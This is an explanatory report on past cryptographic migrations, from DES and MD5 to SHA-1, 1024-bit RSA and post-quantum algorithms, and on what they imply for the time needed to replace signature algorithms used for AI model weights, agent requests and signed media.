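# What past cryptographic migrations teach about signing AI models, agents and content

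## Signatures, certificates and what it takes to replace them

A digital signature is a short string of data that a signer computes from a file or message using a secret number, the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key made the signature and that nobody has changed the file or message since. Software updates and web connections have relied on signatures for decades. Companies have recently begun to sign the weights of AI models, the requests that AI agents send, and the images and videos that cameras and generators produce.

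Signature algorithms become less secure as computers get faster and mathematicians find shortcuts. A large quantum computer would break the public-key algorithms in general use today, which is why there is now a push towards post-quantum ones. A cryptographic migration replaces an algorithm, a key size or a key for all signers and all verifiers (the people and programs that check signatures), and it ends when the verifiers refuse the old one. Such transitions have historically taken several decades, according to Barker, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

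### One signature from start to finish

To sign an update, a software company first runs the file through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a digest of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) requires that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given digest, or two different inputs that share one. If an attacker could produce a harmless file and a harmful file with the same digest, the company might sign the harmless file and the attacker could move the signature to the harmful one.

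The company then signs the digest with its private key. In RSA, the oldest of the three algorithms that the NIST standard approves, the public key is a pair of numbers (n, e), where n is the product of two large secret primes. The private key is a number d that is easy to compute for someone who knows the primes and, as far as anyone has shown, infeasible on ordinary computers for someone who doesn't, provided n is large enough. If h is the digest, padded to the right length, the signature is

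s = h^d mod n

and a verifier accepts it if s^e mod n gives back h. Anyone who managed to factor n could compute d and sign as the company. This is why key sizes have had to grow: as Barker and colleagues recount, NIST required n to be at least 1,024 bits long in 2000 and at least 2,048 bits from 2013, because factoring methods and computers had both improved.

The signature alone proves only that somebody held a certain key. In NIST's example, anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The company therefore gets a certificate from a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that checks the company's identity and signs a statement that the public key belongs to the company. The certificate also carries a serial number and the dates between which it is valid. The company publishes the file, the signature and the certificate together.

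On a customer's computer, the update program hashes the file again and checks the signature with the public key in the certificate. It must also check that the certificate can be trusted. The CA that issued it often has a certificate from a higher CA, and the chain runs up to a trust anchor, a public key that the verifier accepts without further proof. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), the internet standard for certificates, describes how to check this chain. The verifier starts with the trust anchor's key and takes the certificates one at a time. For each, it checks that the current key verifies the signature, that today's date falls within the validity period, that the issuer has not revoked the certificate, and that the issuer's name is the expected one. If any check fails, it rejects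 the chain; otherwise, it uses the public key in that certificate to check the next one.

Verifiers get the trust anchor by a trustworthy route outside the chain, usually inside the software they installed, because nothing in the chain authenticates it. Browsers, PDF readers and similar programs each use a trust list, the published set of anchors that the verifiers of one scheme agree to accept.

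Revocation cancels a certificate before it expires, for instance because someone has stolen the private key. In the classic method, the CA regularly publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the CA issues its list once a week, news of a theft may take a week to reach verifiers. Online checks are faster, but the verifier has to trust the service that answers them.

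The standard check uses the current date, so a signature from 2026 may fail in 2030 because the certificate has expired. The verifier could instead test whether the certificate was valid when the company signed, but it cannot rely on the date the company gives, since a thief with the key could write any date. The verifier therefore needs a trusted time-stamp, which is a statement signed by a third party that the signature existed at a certain time.

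A CA can also issue a certificate to the wrong party, either by mistake or because an attacker has compromised the CA. Transparency logs let the victim find out, although they don't stop the certificate from working. They are public records that anyone can read and that the operator can only add to. In October 2025, the web infrastructure company Cloudflare explained that a CA on the web must submit each certificate to at least two logs before issuing it, and that each log returns a signed receipt. The logs had recently exposed a rogue certificate for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public name-lookup service.

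A migration has to replace every signature used in connecting to a website. A first visit to Cloudflare's website involves five: two in the certificate chain, one on the connection itself and two on log receipts.

### The five stages of a migration

A complete replacement goes through five stages:

1. A standards body specifies the replacement, and others specify how each protocol and file format will carry it.
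2. Software makers add the code that checks the new signatures, and verifiers install it.
3. Signers begin to use the new algorithm.
4. Verifiers accept signatures of either kind.
5. Verifiers refuse the old algorithm.

The stages overlap, and each includes smaller steps. After NIST published ML-DSA, its main post-quantum signature algorithm, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, still had to decide how certificates would use it. According to Cloudflare, it took almost a year to settle two details, the format of the private key and whether one component may hash the message before another signs it.

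Software support also comes in stages, as Müller describes for DNSSEC, the system of signatures that protects the internet's directory of names. A new algorithm first has to enter a few shared cryptographic libraries, then the programs that sign and check records. After that, the operators, registrars and registries who publish the keys all have to support it. Some verifiers are ready early. Cloudflare's lookup service, for example, now checks DNSSEC signatures made with ML-DSA, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS238*.

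To issue post-quantum certificates, a certificate authority needs new hardware to hold its keys, an audit of that hardware, and permission from the industry forum that sets the rules for web certificates. In October 2025, no public post-quantum certificates were in use on the web.

The most explicit plan for such a sequence was written for the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), the system that certifies which networks hold which internet addresses. *Algorithm Agility Procedure for the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* (Gagliano, Kent and Turner, 2013) sets five dated milestones. By the first date, CAs must be able to issue certificates under the new algorithm, and by the second they must have reissued everything under it. From the third date, every verifier must process the new signatures. After the fourth, called the "twilight" date, anyone may drop the old algorithm, and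 by the fifth, the end-of-life date, everyone must have dropped it.

Here the signers finish before the verifiers have to start, the reverse of stages 2 and 3 above. This does no harm, because the new signatures are stored in a separate place that unprepared verifiers don't read. If too many participants miss a date, the community has to publish a later one, and if the new algorithm turns out to be weak, everyone goes back to the old one. Nobody has yet carried out this plan. *PQC for RPKI*, an IETF draft from July 2026, still lists RSA with 2,048-bit keys and SHA-256 as the algorithms in production, the same pair as in 2013.

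### Why the benefit comes last

During stage 4 a verifier accepts a signature under either algorithm. An attacker who wants to fool it will pick whichever is easier to forge, so the cost of a forgery is

min(cost under the old algorithm, cost under the new one)

and adding a stronger algorithm leaves that minimum where it was. Suppose the software company has moved to ML-DSA, and an attacker has learned to break RSA. The attacker forges an RSA signature in the company's name and sends it to a customer whose update program still accepts RSA. The company's new key never comes into it. Making a verifier settle for the weaker algorithm in this way is a downgrade attack. The most profitable target would be a CA's key, since, as Feisty Duck's *The State of Post-Quantum Cryptography* observes, an attacker who can forge a CA's signature can mint certificates for anyone.

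Gagliano and colleagues openly accept that during the years a transition takes, the RPKI remains exposed to whatever weakness prompted it. Cloudflare (2026) makes the same point about the web, where servers must keep supporting old browsers and so cannot switch off the old algorithms. It suggests partial protections in the meantime, including transparency logs.

A verifier that refuses the old algorithm is safe from these forgeries at once, even while others still use it, provided it can do without the signers who haven't moved. An organisation that runs both ends of a connection can go through all five stages on its own schedule.

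Everyone else has little incentive to switch. A signer who drops the old algorithm early loses every customer whose software cannot check the new one. A signer who keeps both pays for two sets of keys and certificates but gets no added protection while verifiers still accept the old set. Verifiers gain little from adding code to check new signatures until somebody makes them, and if they refuse the old ones, they turn away legitimate files. Barker and colleagues report that server administrators are often reluctant to disable even prohibited algorithms because they fear that someone will no longer be able to connect.

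Encryption is moving to post-quantum algorithms faster than signatures are. Once a browser and a server both support post-quantum key exchange, their connection is protected against someone who records it today and hopes to decrypt it later, even if nobody else upgrades. By October 2025, more than half of the human traffic that Cloudflare handled had this protection, but there were no public post-quantum certificates. Incentives explain a good part of this difference, but not all of it, since post-quantum signatures are also awkwardly large.

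A live connection also lets the browser announce which algorithms it supports, so the server can pick a matching certificate. Someone signing a file, such as model weights or media, cannot adapt the signature this way because they don't know who will open the file or with what software. DNSSEC has the same problem and has dealt with it by signing everything with every algorithm in use, as IETF's *Multiple Algorithm Rules in DNSSEC* (2025) explains.

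### Three kinds of replacement

Replacing a compromised signing key requires the fewest changes. The signer reports the theft, and the CA revokes the old certificate and issues one for a new key. Verifiers learn of the revocation through their usual check and keep the same software and trust anchors. The hard parts are acting quickly and telling the owner's signatures from the thief's.

A trust anchor is harder to replace because no CA above it can revoke it or introduce its successor. The new anchor has to reach every verifier through a software update or a new edition of the trust list. Any verifier that misses the change will reject valid signatures under the new anchor and keep accepting signatures under the old one.

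A key belongs to one algorithm, so when an algorithm is replaced, every signer and every CA, including the trust anchors, needs a new key. Every verifier also needs new code. The order of these changes matters too. In the RPKI, a CA cannot obtain a certificate under the new algorithm until the CA above it supports that algorithm. Gagliano and colleagues provide no emergency version of their procedure for changing RPKI algorithms, because they do not believe one is feasible with so many participants. The lack of one is worrying because a sudden break in an algorithm would have the same effect as the theft of every key that uses it.

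### What the three AI uses sign

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored in files that may run to hundreds of gigabytes. The team that trains a large model is usually not the one that deploys it, and copies pass through public hubs in between. The model-signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has the developer sign the weights during training. The hub checks the signature at upload, a company checks it before building the model into an application, and another developer checks it before building a new model from it. Signers can use a bare key pair, a certificate they issue to themselves, or Sigstore, a public signing service with a transparency log.

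An AI agent is a program that uses a model to act on someone's behalf, for example by booking travel or calling another company's software. Typically, the operator, or a platform that vouches for it, signs a credential recording whose agent it is and perhaps what it may do, and the agent's software signs individual requests with its own key. The website, service or other agent that receives a request checks the signatures. Most of these signatures matter for only seconds or minutes, although some may need to be checked much later in an audit or a dispute.

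The main standard for signing media files comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera, editing program or image generator writes a record of how it made or changed the file, adds a hash of the content, and signs the record with its private key. The record usually travels inside the file. A viewer's application checks the signature and the hash, and looks for the signer's certificate authority on a trust list. C2PA plans to support ML-DSA once the common cryptographic libraries do so reliably, so its migration depends on stage 2.

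In all three cases, a valid signature shows who vouched for something and that it has not changed since, but not that it is true or safe. A developer can sign a model that has a hidden flaw, and an agent with valid credentials can still do damage. A camera can sign an authentic photograph of a staged scene, and C2PA warns that provenance information alone cannot establish whether content is accurate. NIST notes that a failed check permits no inference about whether the data is correct, only that this key does not verify this signature. When verifiers stop accepting an old algorithm, viewers lose a way to tell where photographs signed with it came from, but the accuracy of those photographs does not change.

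## Estimating how long the replacement will take

The measured length of a past migration depends heavily on the start and end dates chosen. For the move to the encryption standard AES, Barker and colleagues count 23 years, while Campbell (2025), in *Estimating Migration Timelines for Enterprises Transitioning to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, counts about five. A forecast for a new scheme therefore needs several dates from each past migration.

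The table below gives five dates for each of six technologies. DES and triple DES are ciphers, which keep data secret. MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, RSA is the signature algorithm described above, and TLS is the protocol that secures web connections. Italics mark commonly cited dates that a planner should check against the original documents.

| Old technology | First published weakness | Replacement standardised | End date announced | General refusal | Last official permission |
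|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | June 1977 | 1999 (triple DES), Nov 2001 (AES) | May 2005 | no common date | 19 May 2007 |
| Triple DES | by 2012 | Nov 2001 (AES) | 2019 | no common date | 31 Dec 2023 |
| MD5 | *1993* (one component), *2004* (whole function) | *1995* (SHA-1) | April 2010 | *Oct 2012* (Firefox) | *never a US federal standard* |
| SHA-1 | 2005 | *2002* (SHA-2) | 2006 | 2017 (browsers) | end of 2030 |
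| 1024-bit RSA | *2003* (cost estimate) | 2000 (longer keys allowed) | April 2010 | *May 2015* (Firefox) | 2013 |
| TLS 1.0 and 1.1 | *2011* (practical attack on 1.0) | *2008* (TLS 1.2) | *Oct 2018* | *2020* (browsers) | *2021* |

The next table shows the number of years to the end of each migration. We count a migration as ended when the old cryptography was generally refused or, if that never happened, when the last official permission to use it ended.

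| Old technology | From first weakness | From replacement standard | From announced end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 30 | 5½ (AES) | 2 |
| Triple DES | at least 11 | 22 | 4 to 5 |
| MD5 | 19, or 8 from 2004 | 17 | 2½ |
| SHA-1 | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| 1024-bit RSA | 12 | 15 | 5 |
| TLS 1.0 and 1.1 | 9 | 12 | about 2 |

In four of the six cases, ten years or more passed between the publication of the replacement's standard and the announcement of an end date. The end usually came within five years of that announcement. SHA-1 is the exception, probably because the 2006 announcement came from NIST, which could set rules for federal agencies but not browsers. The browser makers acted much later, and Campbell credits them with forcing the change.

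### DES, and a stopgap that outlived it

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. DES encrypts data in blocks of 64 bits under a 56-bit key, so an attacker can break it by trying at most 2^56 keys. When the proposal came out in 1975, the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie estimated that a $650 million machine could try them all in a week. By the time he and Martin Hellman published their analysis in June 1977, the estimate had fallen to a $20 million machine that would take a day, as Diffie (1998) recalls in *Foreword to Cracking DES*.

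The standards agency replied that DES was adequate for its expected life of 15 years. Critics answered that DES would be very hard to change once it was in wide use. *Data Encryption Standard*, NIST's history of the cipher, shows that they were right. After 23 years DES was still a federal standard, and American financial firms depended on it almost entirely, even though people had already broken it in public. In 1997 a network of computers found a DES key in about five months, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for about $130,000 that took four and a half days on average.

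NIST's answer in 1999 was triple DES, which runs DES three times on each block with two or three different keys. Owners could easily modify their DES systems to use it. NIST intended it as an interim measure until a better cipher was ready, and that cipher, AES, won approval in November 2001. A few months earlier, NIST's head of computer security, Ed Roback, had predicted that the transition from DES would take 10 to 15 years (Jackson, 2001, *NIST reworks crypto rule*). Federal permission to use DES on its own ended only six years after his forecast. But many users had moved to triple DES, and permission to encrypt with it lasted more than 22 years after the forecast.

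Investment in existing equipment explains part of the delay. The Federal Register's *Announcing Approval of the Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3* (2005) summarises the fifteen comments NIST received on its 2004 proposal to withdraw DES. Seven supported the withdrawal, and three opposed it because organisations had invested heavily in DES technology. Agencies got two more years to move, and NIST's *DES Transition Plan* (2005) let them keep using triple DES "for the foreseeable future".

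The stopgap also reduced the pressure to finish moving to AES. Triple DES was slower than AES, but nobody could search all its possible keys, so agencies that kept using it faced no obvious penalty. NIST tightened the rules gradually (NIST, 2023). In 2012 it limited users of the three-key version to 2^32 blocks per key, or about 34 gigabytes, and in 2017 to 2^20 blocks, or about 8 megabytes. It didn't announce an end date until 2019. Since the end of 2023, federal agencies may use triple DES to read old data but not to encrypt new data.

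### MD5 and the supplier that kept using it

MD5 was once the usual hash function for signing certificates. Cryptographers found a flaw in one of its components in 1993, and in 2004 they produced full collisions, pairs of different inputs with the same digest. Many people still considered the danger theoretical because the early collisions consisted of meaningless data.

On 30 December 2008, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues showed in *MD5 considered harmful today* (2008) that they could use an MD5 collision to create their own certificate authority (CA). They prepared two certificates with the same MD5 digest, one for an ordinary website and one for a CA. This required predicting the serial number and dates that the real CA would insert. They then bought a signature on the website certificate, which was equally valid on the CA certificate. With the signed CA certificate, they could have issued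 certificates that browsers would accept for any website. The attack should not have been a surprise, because three researchers had published most of the theory in 2007, as Sotirov (2008) noted.

By 2008, most CAs had stopped using MD5. Finney (2008), in *MD5 considered harmful today*, reports the researchers' finding that six CAs still used it and that about 9,000 of the 30,000 certificates in their sample had MD5 signatures. RapidSSL had issued 97% of those 9,000, and the researchers used its signature in their attack. An industry average would not have shown the risk, because one slow CA was enough to expose every website, including those whose own CAs had stopped using MD5 years earlier.

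The remaining CAs then stopped issuing MD5 certificates, but browsers still had to accept the existing ones. In April 2010, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, announced that it would refuse them from 30 June 2011 (Wilson, 2010, *Dates for Phasing out MD5-based signatures and 1024-bit moduli*). It explained that an immediate refusal would have affected many certificates still in use. The change came more than a year late, in Firefox 16 in October 2012. Even then, Mozilla warned that other programs built on the same cryptographic library would keep accepting MD5 until a separate fix.

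In May 2012, before that change arrived, researchers discovered the espionage malware Flame. Its makers had used an MD5 collision to forge a certificate that made their code look like Microsoft's, and they spread it as a fake Windows update. The signature they exploited came from a Microsoft licensing service that still used MD5. A survey of website certificates, like the one in 2008, would not have found it. An organisation has to search its own systems for such uses, and Microsoft had apparently overlooked this one.

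### 1024-bit RSA and the certificates that had to expire

Replacing 1,024-bit RSA keys took until 2015, even though it should have been the easiest of these migrations. The algorithm stayed the same, so nobody had to wait for a new design, and the standard had allowed longer keys since 2000.

Short keys were hard to replace partly because the trust anchors used them too. Mozilla pointed out in 2010 that a weak hash function matters only in certificates below the root, whereas a short key is dangerous in the root as well. Mozilla therefore had to remove the roots that used short keys. Its April 2010 plan required CAs to stop issuing 1,024-bit certificates by the end of that year and scheduled the removal of the roots for the end of 2013.

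Neither date held. The later version of Mozilla's *Dates for Phasing out MD5-based signatures and 1024-bit moduli* changes "must" to "should" and allows a CA to issue a short key to a customer with a specific reason, such as device compatibility. Hardware that cannot handle longer keys has to be replaced, and how long that takes depends on the owner's budget.

The roots stayed because of old certificates. The CA Symantec told Mozilla that before October 2010 it had sold five-year certificates, many of which would remain valid until 2015. Removing the roots on time would have broken the websites of customers who had done nothing wrong. According to Wilson, in *Remove or turn off trust bits for 1024-bit root certs*, the last changes came with Firefox 38, which Mozilla released in May 2015. That is close to the date found by adding the certificates' five-year life to their last sale in 2010.

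Sites whose own keys were long enough could also have problems. Red Hat's *Compatibility changes related to CA certificates with 1024-bit RSA keys* notes that most certificates issued under the old roots already had stronger keys and were still valid, so many servers would keep their existing configuration after the roots were removed.

### What the US government learned from moving to SHA-256

The US government runs its own certificate authorities, the Federal PKI (public key infrastructure), which issue the certificates on employees' identity cards. After researchers found a weakness in SHA-1 in 2005, NIST urged agencies in 2006 to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010. From 1 January 2011, every new card had to carry certificates signed with SHA-256.

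The Federal PKI (2011) set out the plan in a list of questions and answers dated 18 January, after the deadline had passed. Agencies were to first list every application that used certificates, then ask vendors which versions supported SHA-256, and test whether each application could accept the new certificates, process data signed with SHA-256 and produce SHA-256 signatures. An agency that wasn't ready could connect to a separate SHA-1 root, which was due to shut down on 31 December 2013, if it wrote a letter accepting the risk. People with new cards could not use them to log in to an application until the agency upgraded it.

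The new trust anchor was late too. The government created it on 1 December 2010, a month before the deadline. According to Microsoft's *Deployment of the new Federal Common Policy CA Root Certificate*, Windows Update would start delivering it on 22 March 2011, nine days before the old root was due to close. But the planners had arranged for certificates linking the old root to the new one, which gave computers without the new anchor until the end of 2013 to get it.

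The officials in charge published their own review in May 2011, the Federal PKI Policy Authority's *SHA-256 Transition Lessons Learned* (2011). It does not count the applications that failed, but the complaints are specific:

- Agencies had no shared test environment that resembled their working systems, and no common place to find out which products worked.
- A year's notice was too short, because agencies budget two years ahead.
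- Vendors had little reason to hurry. The review calls for "a big stick", by which it means requirements in purchasing contracts and one office speaking to vendors for the whole government.
- Old trust paths left behind in systems could cause faults, and careless management of changes led to errors.
- It would have been better to build the new infrastructure beside the old one and let the old certificates "die a natural death".

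The second deadline also failed. In November 2013, the FPKI Certificate Policy Working Group's *Move SHA-1 policies from Common Policy to FBCA* proposed deleting the end date because some participants would still need SHA-1 after it. The proposal estimated that the change would cost nothing, since those participants were already running the necessary CAs. It was approved on 2 December, 29 days before the root was due to close. In April 2019, GSA's *Upcoming Migration of Federal PKI Certificate Repository Services* still listed the SHA-1 root among the CAs whose data the government hosted, although this doesn't prove that anyone still used it.

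Progress was no better outside the government. In February 2014, 98% of web certificates still had SHA-1 signatures, according to a survey cited in Route Fifty's *Why so slow to move off SHA-1?* (2014).

The Defense Department's schedule suggests that much of the delay was a matter of priority. In 2013 it planned to issue its first SHA-256 cards in October 2018. The Department of Defense's *Revised Schedule to Update DoD Public Key Infrastructure Certificates* (2015) moved the date up to April 2016, citing recent cybersecurity events. The extra 30 months in the original plan were evidently not technically necessary. Even on the faster schedule, the last SHA-1 cards would stay in circulation until April 2019, more than eight years after the federal deadline.

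### Why post-quantum key exchange spread quickly

The fastest large migration so far is the move to hybrid post-quantum key exchange. A browser and a server agree on a secret key by two methods, an older one and ML-KEM, and combine the results, so an eavesdropper has to break both. Cloudflare turned this on by default in October 2022, and heise online's *Cloudflare Report* attributes the growth in its use since then to browser updates.

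The method protected 29% of human web traffic on Cloudflare's network at the start of 2025 (InfoQ, 2025) and 52% by the end of that year (Cloudflare, 2025). *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (TechnologyChecker, 2026), which draws on Cloudflare's data, reports that the share of all requests, including those from bots, rose from 32.0% in the third quarter of 2025 to 57.3% a year later. The two series count different traffic, so the 25-point rise within the second is a better measure of recent growth than the difference between 52% and 57.3%.

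Very few organisations had to agree to deploy post-quantum encryption on the web. Cloudflare's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* states that the company enabled it on every domain it serves, so the websites' owners had to do nothing. A handful of browser makers added support through automatic updates. No certificate authority had to buy hardware, no trust list had to change, and old browsers could still connect without it. In the Federal PKI, by contrast, each application had an owner, a vendor and a budget.

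These figures also make the fast case look faster than it is. They cover visitors' connections to one large network, Cloudflare's, which measures separately whether its customers' own servers support the new method. More importantly, the 57% measures adoption. Servers that accept the new method still accept the old one, so this migration has not ended by the standard of the tables above. The DES migration would also look faster if it were counted as finished when half its users had left.

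### Different clocks, and the cases nobody counts

Campbell counts 7 years for SHA-1, from 2010 to 2017, when browsers stopped accepting it. Counting from the first attack in 2005 gives 12 years, or 25 if the count continues to NIST's final date in 2030. For AES, Campbell counts 5 years, from 2001 to 2006, while Barker and colleagues count 23, ending when NIST disallowed triple DES. The longest defensible count in this family is 46 years, from Diffie and Hellman's 1977 paper to 2023.

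These counts are all valid, but they serve different purposes. Someone planning the work needs the time from committing to the replacement to refusing the old scheme. Measuring how long users stay exposed requires starting at the first practical attack. An organisation that must serve the slowest participants should count to the last date the old scheme is permitted, or even later.

The well-documented cases are also unrepresentative. Browser makers and NIST keep public records, and both have unusual power over the people who must change. Private systems get less attention. Litmaath (2025) reported in *SHA-1 CAs in WLCG* that in November 2025, twenty years after the first attack on SHA-1, some certificate authorities in the computing grid that serves the particle physics laboratory CERN still used it in root certificates or revocation lists. Newer versions of the operating system on the grid's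 machines reject SHA-1 by default, so administrators had to choose between weakening their security settings and losing contact with those authorities. The sample also leaves out migrations that a single company finished in a few months through a software update, because nobody had a reason to write about them. The typical duration could therefore be longer or shorter than the tables suggest. The missing slow migrations are more relevant than the missing fast ones to a scheme with many independent verifiers.

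### A worked estimate

Suppose a consortium runs a scheme for signing files. Several hundred companies sign files with it, and fifty software makers that the consortium doesn't control have built verifiers. The replacement starts when the consortium commits to a new algorithm that a standards body has already approved, and ends when most of the verifiers reject new files signed with the old one. The figures below are judgements, based where possible on the cases above.

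| Step | Low (years) | Middle (years) | High (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the new signatures and get them into software libraries | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Update the verifiers | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Move the signers and let old certificates expire | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Delay past the announced date | 0 | 1½ | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 9½ | 18 |

The estimate for the first step is mostly judgement, with the slow progress of ML-DSA certificates as a rough guide. For the verifiers, the low figure assumes automatic updates like those of browsers. The middle figure allows two years for a budget cycle and one for installation, and the high figure is roughly the time between the federal SHA-256 deadline and the Defense Department's deadline for preparing its computers. Certificates are assumed to last one year in the low case, three in the middle case, like those on federal cards, and five in the high case, like Symantec's.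 The delay of a year and a half is based on Mozilla, which overran both of its dates by about 16 months. The high figure for delay is based on the federal SHA-1 root, which the government still listed more than five years after its planned closure.

Adding the steps overstates the total somewhat, since some can overlap. But the delays are probably linked, because signers and verifiers wait for each other, which gives the consortium a reason to postpone the refusal. The low estimate is unlikely because it requires all fifty software makers to behave like browser makers. About ten years is a reasonable planning figure, and 18 years is possible even without unusual bad luck.

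Campbell similarly estimates that a complete post-quantum migration would take 8 to 12 years for a medium-sized enterprise and 12 to 15 years or more for a large one. These estimates are also largely judgements, so the agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

These estimates assume that the consortium immediately commits and names an end date. In the six historical cases, the end date was announced between about three and a half and eighteen years after the replacement was approved, and a similar wait would add those years to the total. According to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*, a recent US executive order sets a 2030 deadline for post-quantum migration, and Cloudflare is aiming for 2029. A scheme that committed in December 2026 would meet the 2030 deadline only on the low estimate. On the middle estimate, it would finish in 2036.

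## Deciding when to start

A replacement that takes nine or ten years has to begin long before the old algorithm fails. The usual rule for choosing the start date comes from encryption and needs some changes to fit signatures.

### Mosca's inequality

The rule is due to Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Let X be the number of years that data must stay protected, Y the number of years the migration will take, and Z the number of years until someone can break the old algorithm. An organisation is late if

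X + Y > Z

Suppose a hospital sends encrypted medical records that must stay secret for 20 years, and its migration will take 5. The last record it sends under the old algorithm leaves in year 5 and must stay secret until year 25. An eavesdropper can store the encrypted records and wait. If the algorithm breaks in year 15, the eavesdropper reads everything the hospital sent during the migration, 5 to 10 years too early. The hospital cannot prevent this by then, because the eavesdropper already has the copies. This attack is called "harvest now, decrypt later".

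### What changes for signatures

A signature keeps nothing secret, so there is nothing to gain from recording it. The attacker needs a verifier that will accept a forgery. When a user logs in to a server by signing a challenge, the server decides on the spot, and someone who learns to forge in year 10 cannot go back and log in in year 3. The attack works only if the server still accepts the old algorithm after year Z. X therefore drops out, and the server's owner is late if

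Y > Z

where Y runs until the verifiers refuse the old algorithm.

Stored files are a harder case. Suppose the algorithm breaks in 2040, and in 2045 a court receives a photograph dated 2029 and signed with that algorithm. The camera may have signed it in 2029, but a forger could have signed it in 2045 and backdated it. The court can reject all such photographs, including the genuine ones, or ask for proof that the signature existed before 2040. A time-stamp signed with the same algorithm would not prove this, because the forger could have made that too.

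Without proof of date, verifiers must keep accepting old signatures until nobody needs the last file that carries one. That takes X years after the signers stop, so Mosca's original inequality applies. With proof of date, the scheme is late if

max(Y, P) > Z

where P is the number of years until every file worth keeping has its proof. P can be much smaller than Y. The owner of an archive can collect proofs without waiting for anyone else's software, and verifiers can learn to check them later, even after the break. (The proofs need renewing as their own algorithms age.)

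### The "forge later" argument

Some cryptographers warn of a counterpart to harvesting, "trust now, forge later". A manufacturer that builds an old public key into a device today is trusting whoever can use the matching private key for as long as the device runs. The attacker doesn't have to collect anything in the meantime, because the public key is available to anyone. *CNSA 2.0*, a guide from PostQuantum.com, points out that a router sold in 2025 may still be in service in 2040. Its owner may have no way to change the algorithm that checks its firmware.

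The usual reply is that attackers can't target signatures retroactively the way they can secrets. A break in 2040 does not undo a login from 2026, and the defender can prevent all the damage by refusing the old algorithm any time before the break. Adam Back, who runs the Bitcoin company Blockstream, argued this month that signatures are less urgent than encryption, according to EconoTimes' *Adam Back Questions NSA Push for Quantum-Resistant Standards* (2026). He has an interest in the answer because Bitcoin depends on signatures that would be hard to replace.

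The reply holds for logins but fails for devices that nobody can update and for archives without proof of date. Even where it holds, it removes only X from the inequality, and Y tends to be larger for signatures. A company that can switch its key exchange in two years, and whose secrets last eight, must start ten years before the break. The file-signing consortium in the worked estimate above needs about nine and a half years just to get verifiers to refuse the old signatures, so the two should start at almost the same time.

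### Three signatures under two values of Z

The table applies that nine-and-a-half-year estimate to three kinds of signature, assuming that signers keep using the old algorithm until the migration ends. The values of Z are illustrative. A Z of 4 years puts the break in December 2030, and a Z of 15 years puts it in December 2041.

| Signed item | X | Years needed before the break | If Z = 4 | If Z = 15 |
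|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's token | 1 hour | 9½ | late by 5½ | 5½ to spare |
| Model weights, no proof of date | 10 years | 19½ | late by 15½ | late by 4½ |
| Photograph, no proof of date | 50 years | 59½ | late by 55½ | late by 44½ |
| Weights or photograph, with proof of date | 10 or 50 years | 9½ | late by 5½ | 5½ to spare |

If the break comes in 2041, the tokens need no special treatment unless an operator keeps them as evidence for a later dispute, in which case they need proof of date like any other stored file. Weights signed in 2036 would still be in use in 2046, after the break, but their developer, if it still exists, could sign them again with the new algorithm. A fifty-year-old photograph's camera is probably gone and the photographer may be dead, so someone must have obtained proof of the photograph's date before the break.

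If the break comes in 2030, verifiers would keep accepting new forgeries for five and a half years. Proof of date would still protect the older photographs if verifiers required it. The tokens would be safe only if the scheme cut Y to four years, near the low end of the estimate. A company that runs both the agents and the services they call might manage this.

Signers can also improve these numbers by dropping the old algorithm early. If every developer did so within a year, the last weights signed with it would go out of use in year 11, and verifiers could then refuse all the old signatures without losing anything.

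### What quantum computers and factoring records imply about Z

Z has always been the least certain number in the inequality. In 2015 Mosca estimated a one-in-seven chance that a quantum computer would break some fundamental public-key algorithm by 2026, and a one-in-two chance by 2031. According to *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), no such machine is known to exist, but one may arrive in the coming decade.

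The estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break RSA has fallen sharply. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million error-prone quantum bits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney estimated that fewer than a million such bits could do it in less than a week. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Google, which builds quantum computers itself, has set 2029 as the target for its own migration.

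Ordinary computers have improved at factoring too. The public record for an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026 it was broken twice in 16 days, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude*. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition reached 862 bits with its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude. The AI agents adapted existing open-source programs to run on graphics processors. Weis concluded that many organisations with large fleets of them could now break 1,024-bit keys.

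These records shorten Z for 1,024-bit keys, which browsers gave up in 2015, but reveal little about 2,048-bit ones. The best published method for factoring a large number n takes a number of steps that grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number tens of billions of times as much. Better programs and more processors won't make up that difference soon. A new mathematical method could, because the formula would no longer apply.

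### The disclosures of December 2026

The latest warnings are about new mathematics. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners and suppliers of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's cyber office judged that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

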